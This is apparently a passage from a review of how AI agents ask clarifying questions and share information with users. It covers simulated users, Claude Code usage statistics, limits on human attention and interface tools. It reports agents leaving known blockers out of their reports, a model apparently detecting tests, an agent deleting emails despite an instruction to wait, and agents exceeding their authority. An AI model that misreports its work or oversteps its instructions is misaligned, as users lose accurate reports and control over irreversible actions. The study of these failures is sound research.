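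The simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote short messages. The simulated customers also made fewer accusations than people did when things went wrong.

If a simulated user always explains what is wrong with a bad guess, guessing looks better than it is. This matters for almost every method that trains a model to ask, including STaR-GATE, CollabLLM, SWEET-RL and CIGAsk, which all relied on simulated users. In the earlier example, a guess is right for 40% of users, asking first leads to success 90% of the time, and a question or correction subtracts 0.1. Suppose a rejection without an explanation leaves the assistant to guess again, with another 40% chance of being right.

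| Rejections that don't explain the mistake | Guess first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as with the ordinary simulated operator | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 43%, as with people | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An assistant would learn to guess if trained with the first kind of user and to ask if trained with the second. The rates come from planning tasks and would differ on other tasks, but the example shows that an unrealistic user can inflate an assistant's scores and also teach it the wrong policy. REVOIR's tests with corrections have the same weakness.

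Making simulated users more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings on 50 tasks. It brought some of the simulated users' habits closer to people's but made the overall match worse. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people or their conversations also matched people poorly, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with real customers. The researchers think these models couldn't follow the complex instructions for each task. Suh and colleagues had found that a user model fine-tuned on real messages worked better for training, so a good simulated user probably needs to both write realistically and stick to a goal.

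The automatic score was another problem. τ-bench marks a task as passed if the company's database ends up in the expected state, but the customers considered 71% of the conversations marked as failed to be successful, and a third of those marked as passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A method trained on such a score could raise it without giving people what they want.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. CollabLLM's study with writers was such a check, but most of the other methods haven't had one.

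### Conversations that models could use but not hold

Dai and colleagues found that models did almost equally well with real and simulated users. The models had to work out which of 15 products a shopper wanted from a vague request. Three of them were tested with both kinds of shopper, and they picked the right product 41% of the time with real people and 42% with the simulated shopper.

The design of the shopping study helps reconcile the two results. Its shoppers answered questions but never had to react to a wrong result, and those reactions were where people and the simulated operator differed most in Ask2Decide. The shoppers also described purchases they had already made, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test their simulation of people who are still unsure. The models' scores also changed when the simulated shopper's wishes developed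 differently during a conversation.

The same study also compared models with human askers, which Ask2Decide did not. The 48% that people achieved comes from 50 conversations about five products, in which the shopper's requests were less vague than in the main test. The median model reached about 25% on the same products. When the researchers gave models transcripts of the human askers' conversations, median accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could identify the product from a good conversation but couldn't hold one themselves. The weaker models in Battleship had the opposite problem. The sample is small, and results varied widely by product. People found the right travel mug in only 18% of conversations, and almost no model found it.

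Doing a task and finding out which task someone wants also turned out to be partly separate skills. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on shopping tasks with complete instructions. But after a vague request, their scores for how highly they ranked the right product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that did well with vague requests in shopping also tended to do well with them in programming and office work.

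Training a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 15% to 24%. Its confidence changed more, with the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong falling from 53% to 19%. It still usually chose the wrong product, but it was much more likely to be uncertain when it did, and an agent needs that uncertainty to decide when to ask.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

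Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a task that something it needs, such as a file, is missing. It can stop and ask for it, or do what it can and mention the problem in its report so the user can still fix it. If it does neither, the user may accept incomplete work. Participants in Ask2Decide could reject bad plans because the program showed them a check of each one. Most users have no such check and rely on what the agent tells them.

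In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, the new models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through the summary point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't find this reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra already seemed poorly aligned. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

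One possible cause is that RLHF can give models an incentive to hide error messages, as Emmons and colleagues described. The summary refers to "known obstacles", so the models had noticed the problem and left it out. This may be easier to fix than the failure in Ambig-SWE, where most models didn't recognise that anything was missing. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex by adding instructions.

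## Claude Code at work: questions, interruptions and human attention

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It reads a project, edits files and runs commands, and the user can step in at any time. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so its records show how people and agents share information during real work, without simulated users.

The best public data on Claude Code's questions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers analysed 500,000 whole Claude Code sessions. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, they could see only individual tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message), and they sampled about a million. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the data themselves, so Claude classified how complex each task was, why the agent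 stopped and why people interrupted it.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. These results look better than those from Ambig-SWE, where most models almost never asked unless prompted to.

The table shows the commonest reasons on each side.

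| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
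| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the agent's stops (35% plus 13%) concern what the person wants. Another third concern facts or access that the agent lacks and couldn't get by reasoning about the user's goals. Nearly a third of people's interruptions give the agent something it needed but hadn't asked for.

Anthropic warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also explain some of the pattern. An agent that asked at random, but more often on complex tasks, would produce the same rising rate of questions. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often an answer changed the result. Ask2Decide can measure that because a solver calculates which facts matter, but nobody has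 such a solver for an ordinary programming session.

### How experienced users supervise it

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands, edits files or reads files outside the folder where it started, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. Users can turn these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions.

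Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise Claude. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while people who have turned approvals off have to watch the work and step in.

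That explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of the user's experience. The data also don't show how many of the other 91% of turns contained a mistake that nobody caught.

Agents are also running longer between contacts with a person. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude Code completed before needing a person rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

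### Sessions that wait for a person

People still have to answer agents' questions during these longer runs. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, the agents that the company's employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

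Claude sessions in the study sat idle about 80% of the time, but accounts of this figure differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of elapsed session time to agents waiting for human input, but the article's summary line attributes 80% of session *delays* to this. If delays filled half of a session, waiting would take up only 40% of it. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, supports the first reading, saying that the agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session until a person answers.

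Even then, "idle" may cover several situations. An agent that has asked a question can't continue without the answer, and this is the only idle time that asking causes. An agent that has finished has nothing left to do until the user reads the result. If a session's clock keeps running while the user is at lunch, that hour may count as idle too.

The definition also changes what the six-to-one ratio means. If the six hours are actual work and agents work for only 20% of a session, there are 30 hours of open sessions for each employee hour. If the six hours include waiting, agents work only 1.2 hours per employee hour. Wilmers and colleagues write of hours "worked", which suggests the first reading, though several agents working in parallel within a session could reach six hours with far fewer sessions open.

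Employees have responded by spending more effort managing agents. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, lists examples such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and an agent that checks another's output.

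Hochstein also repeats the study's estimates of how long people would need, at 250 words per minute, just to read what their agents write in a week.

| Team | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the text. Much of it probably doesn't need to be read, but someone has to decide which 2% to read.

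Hochstein mainly objects that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A factory owner loses money when an expensive machine stands still, but a waiting agent generates no text and uses little computing power. Whether the wait is a problem depends on whether somebody needs the result sooner and on what the employee was doing in the meantime. If the employee spent that time on something more valuable than answering the agent, they were right to let it wait.

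### How many agents one person can direct

A small calculation shows why sessions might sit idle even when everyone works hard. Suppose an agent works for $w$ minutes before it needs a person. The person takes $s$ minutes to switch to that session and remember what it was about, and $a$ minutes to answer. While one agent works, the person can attend to $w/(a+s)$ others, so the number of agents they can keep busy is

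$$n = 1 + \frac{w}{a+s}.$$

An agent that asks six questions per hour of work runs for ten minutes between questions. The table starts with that case and then changes one number at a time.

| Agent works alone for | Answering | Switching | Agents one person can keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 7.7 |
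| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 7.7 |
| 45 seconds (the median turn) | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 1.3 |
| 45 minutes (the longest turns) | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 16.0 |

Halving the number of questions raises the limit on how many agents one person can direct from 4.3 to 7.7, and so does making each question four times quicker to answer. With turns of median length, one person can hardly direct a second agent. Real limits are lower because questions arrive at uneven intervals and some agents have to wait.

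Suppose somebody in the first row opens 17 sessions anyway. Answering one question from each takes 51 minutes, and each agent works for only ten of those minutes, so the agents are idle 80% of the time. The person is fully occupied, answering 20 questions an hour. Each answer lets an agent work for ten minutes, so the agents do a total of 3.3 hours of work per hour. Five agents would do the same amount of work and be idle only a third of the time. An idle rate of 80% may therefore mean only that people have opened more sessions than they can keep up with.

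The extra sessions don't increase output, but they needn't reduce it, and they let the person choose which request to answer first. To choose well, the person needs to know how urgent each request is, and the agents signal this badly. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children, one of whom asks for a juice box to be opened "with the same level of concern" as another who is bleeding. Hochstein says this happens because agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing. The user models in assistance games represent what a person wants, but an agent that decides when to interrupt also needs to represent how busy that person is.

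Researchers in human–computer interaction worked on this long before language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) advised designers to consider both a program's uncertainty about the user's goals and the state of the user's attention when timing its help. Later researchers looked for natural breakpoints in people's work, when an interruption would disrupt them least. They usually treated resumption lag, the time someone needs to get back into a task, as the main harm. This lag is part of $s$ in the formula.

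Agents may take up people's attention even when they don't ask anything, an effect this work didn't measure. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, found that people who turned to something else while an agent worked had to keep checking on it, because it could finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. One participant said that "your vigilance is everywhere".

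### The case for fewer questions

People who see the same approval request many times stop reading it. The blog post *the are you sure confirmation step your users learned to click through* (2026) collects evidence from computer security research. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, the visual response to a repeated warning dropped sharply after the second showing. In a 2014 study, people clicked through warnings about unsafe websites in under two seconds. In another, only 14% of users noticed when the text of a confirmation message changed. The post is a second-hand account, and none of these warnings came from an AI agent, but an agent's approval requests are similar in that most are harmless and they all look alike.

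The off-switch game implies that an agent gains nothing by waiting for someone who approves everything, yet the record still shows that a human agreed. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse over time, because long use of automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it. They ask developers to support people's critical judgement instead of simply telling them to check the output.

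Careful people may also let the agent decide. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a realistic data analysis with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

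*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that analysts using Claude Code chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that its opinion had no effect. This could happen if the agent's opinion settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts decided the other 28% themselves, matching the agent half the time by chance. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

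Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the advice, and some may have been persuaded by good arguments. But the result matters for Claude Code, which most often stops to ask the user to choose between approaches. If the agent also recommends one, the user's answer may mostly repeat the agent's preference, and the agent will then treat that answer as evidence of what the user wants. When the choice is a matter of taste, it seems better to present the options without a recommendation.

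Delay is the other reason to ask less. If an agent stops to ask a question two minutes into a job while its user is in a one-hour meeting, it may wait an hour for an answer that takes ten seconds to give. An agent can avoid some of this delay by continuing with other parts of the task, as OpenAI's Codex allows. *The Decision Packet* (2026), another blog post, recommends avoiding routine questions by giving the agent standing instructions, such as permission to repair any obvious broken link. It also recommends that the agent send its remaining questions in one batch, with enough context for the user to decide them.

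The formula shows roughly how much batching helps. In the second row of the table, switching takes three minutes and one person can direct three agents. If each agent saves up three questions while it keeps working, it runs for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of answers and one switch, which raises the limit to 4.3 agents. With a switching time of one minute, the gain is smaller, from 4.3 to 5.3. But an agent that batches its questions works on guesses for up to half an hour, and some of that work may have to be redone.

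### The case for asking before some actions

In February 2026, an agent deleted emails from its user's inbox even though the user had told it to wait for approval. In an October 2026 study, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. That rate depends on the tasks and on the study's definition of their authority, so it can't be applied directly to everyday use.

The inbox case supports enforced approval for dangerous actions more strongly than it supports having agents ask more in general, which is what people often cite such cases to argue for. A model that ignores an instruction to wait may also ignore an instruction to ask. Claude Code's default permission requests don't depend on the model remembering an instruction, because the surrounding software holds the action back until someone responds.

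Requiring approval for irreversible actions needn't take much of people's attention. Of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, only 0.8%, or one in 125, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 20 actions between contacts with its user would need approval about once in every six stretches of work. People might actually read requests that rare. The rate will be much higher for some agents, though, and someone has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Deleting an email, for example, may be reversible in one mail program and permanent in another.

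Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. It considers a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty a safety property that complements permission systems. But it advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers to make sure people can see what an agent is doing and step in.

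OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, which is a narrower condition than ambiguity. Neither company assigns a value to the user's time in its statement, whereas REVOIR and some of the trained models do.

### Showing decisions instead of asking about them

An agent can also make its own choices and display them, so that the user can object without answering anything. Pu and colleagues built a tool for this called Sidecar. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes as it worked, but they mostly found its written reasoning impossible to follow.

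Sidecar is a second chat panel beside the agent's own. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions that the user's request didn't specify, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes the guests need. It also suggests directions to explore, but it can't change the work. If the user dislikes a decision, they can draft a message in Sidecar and send it to the agent when they choose.

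Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools and half made video clips. The waits were short, with a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
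| Waits during which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants found a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working, early enough to change the result. Others noticed what they had left out of their own requests. Participants opened 40% of the decisions and suggestions and could ignore the rest, whereas they can't ignore a question that blocks the work.

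The displays still took effort to follow. One participant described a "loop" in which new suggestions arrived while they were still thinking about the last one. A designer who didn't write code didn't find information about algorithm decisions useful and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. Five participants said they were interested partly because the panel was new, so people might look at it less after a month.

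Sidecar also uses the time reserved for other agents in the calculation above. Someone who spends each wait on the same task will make better decisions about it, but can't direct four agents at once. Four participants said they normally ran several agents at a time, but the study gave everyone only one.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Washington, describes a way to show people what an agent could have done differently after it has finished. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, whose residents get cheaper tickets. The teacher checks the agent's steps, finds that the price matches the website, and discovers the mistake on arrival. Seeing the alternatives before buying the tickets would have shown the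 teacher that the price depended on residence.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 48 people to estimate the answers to two questions about data, before and after seeing an analysis. Each question had nine defensible analyses with different results. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, deliberately chosen from the extremes. For the other, they saw either three or all nine. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

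$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{result shown} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Showing several analyses lowered this weight by about 0.28 and brought people's final estimates closer to the middle of the nine results. It also added about 138 seconds of reading and made the task feel harder, but two-thirds of participants still preferred it. Nine analyses did only slightly better than three, and the study was too small to confirm that difference.

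Only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative when the researchers asked what they would try next. This is a good argument for displaying the agent's decisions, because people can't correct an assumption they don't know it has made. The 138 seconds also compare well with the three minutes per question in the first row of the calculation, if one display can replace several questions.

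The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, where an agent's single answer usually won't be the most extreme one available. The alternatives in the study also came from human experts, and an agent might leave out the one that matters. Running a task several ways takes more computing, and an agent can't do that if the task is to buy the tickets.

Seeing an agent's decisions may also change how much people delegate to it. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), a tool that helps researchers trace an agent's long runs, every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question, and less when they couldn't. One participant reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. That is close to the 86% in the trial with analysts, so a display that includes a recommendation may influence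 the user as much as a question does.
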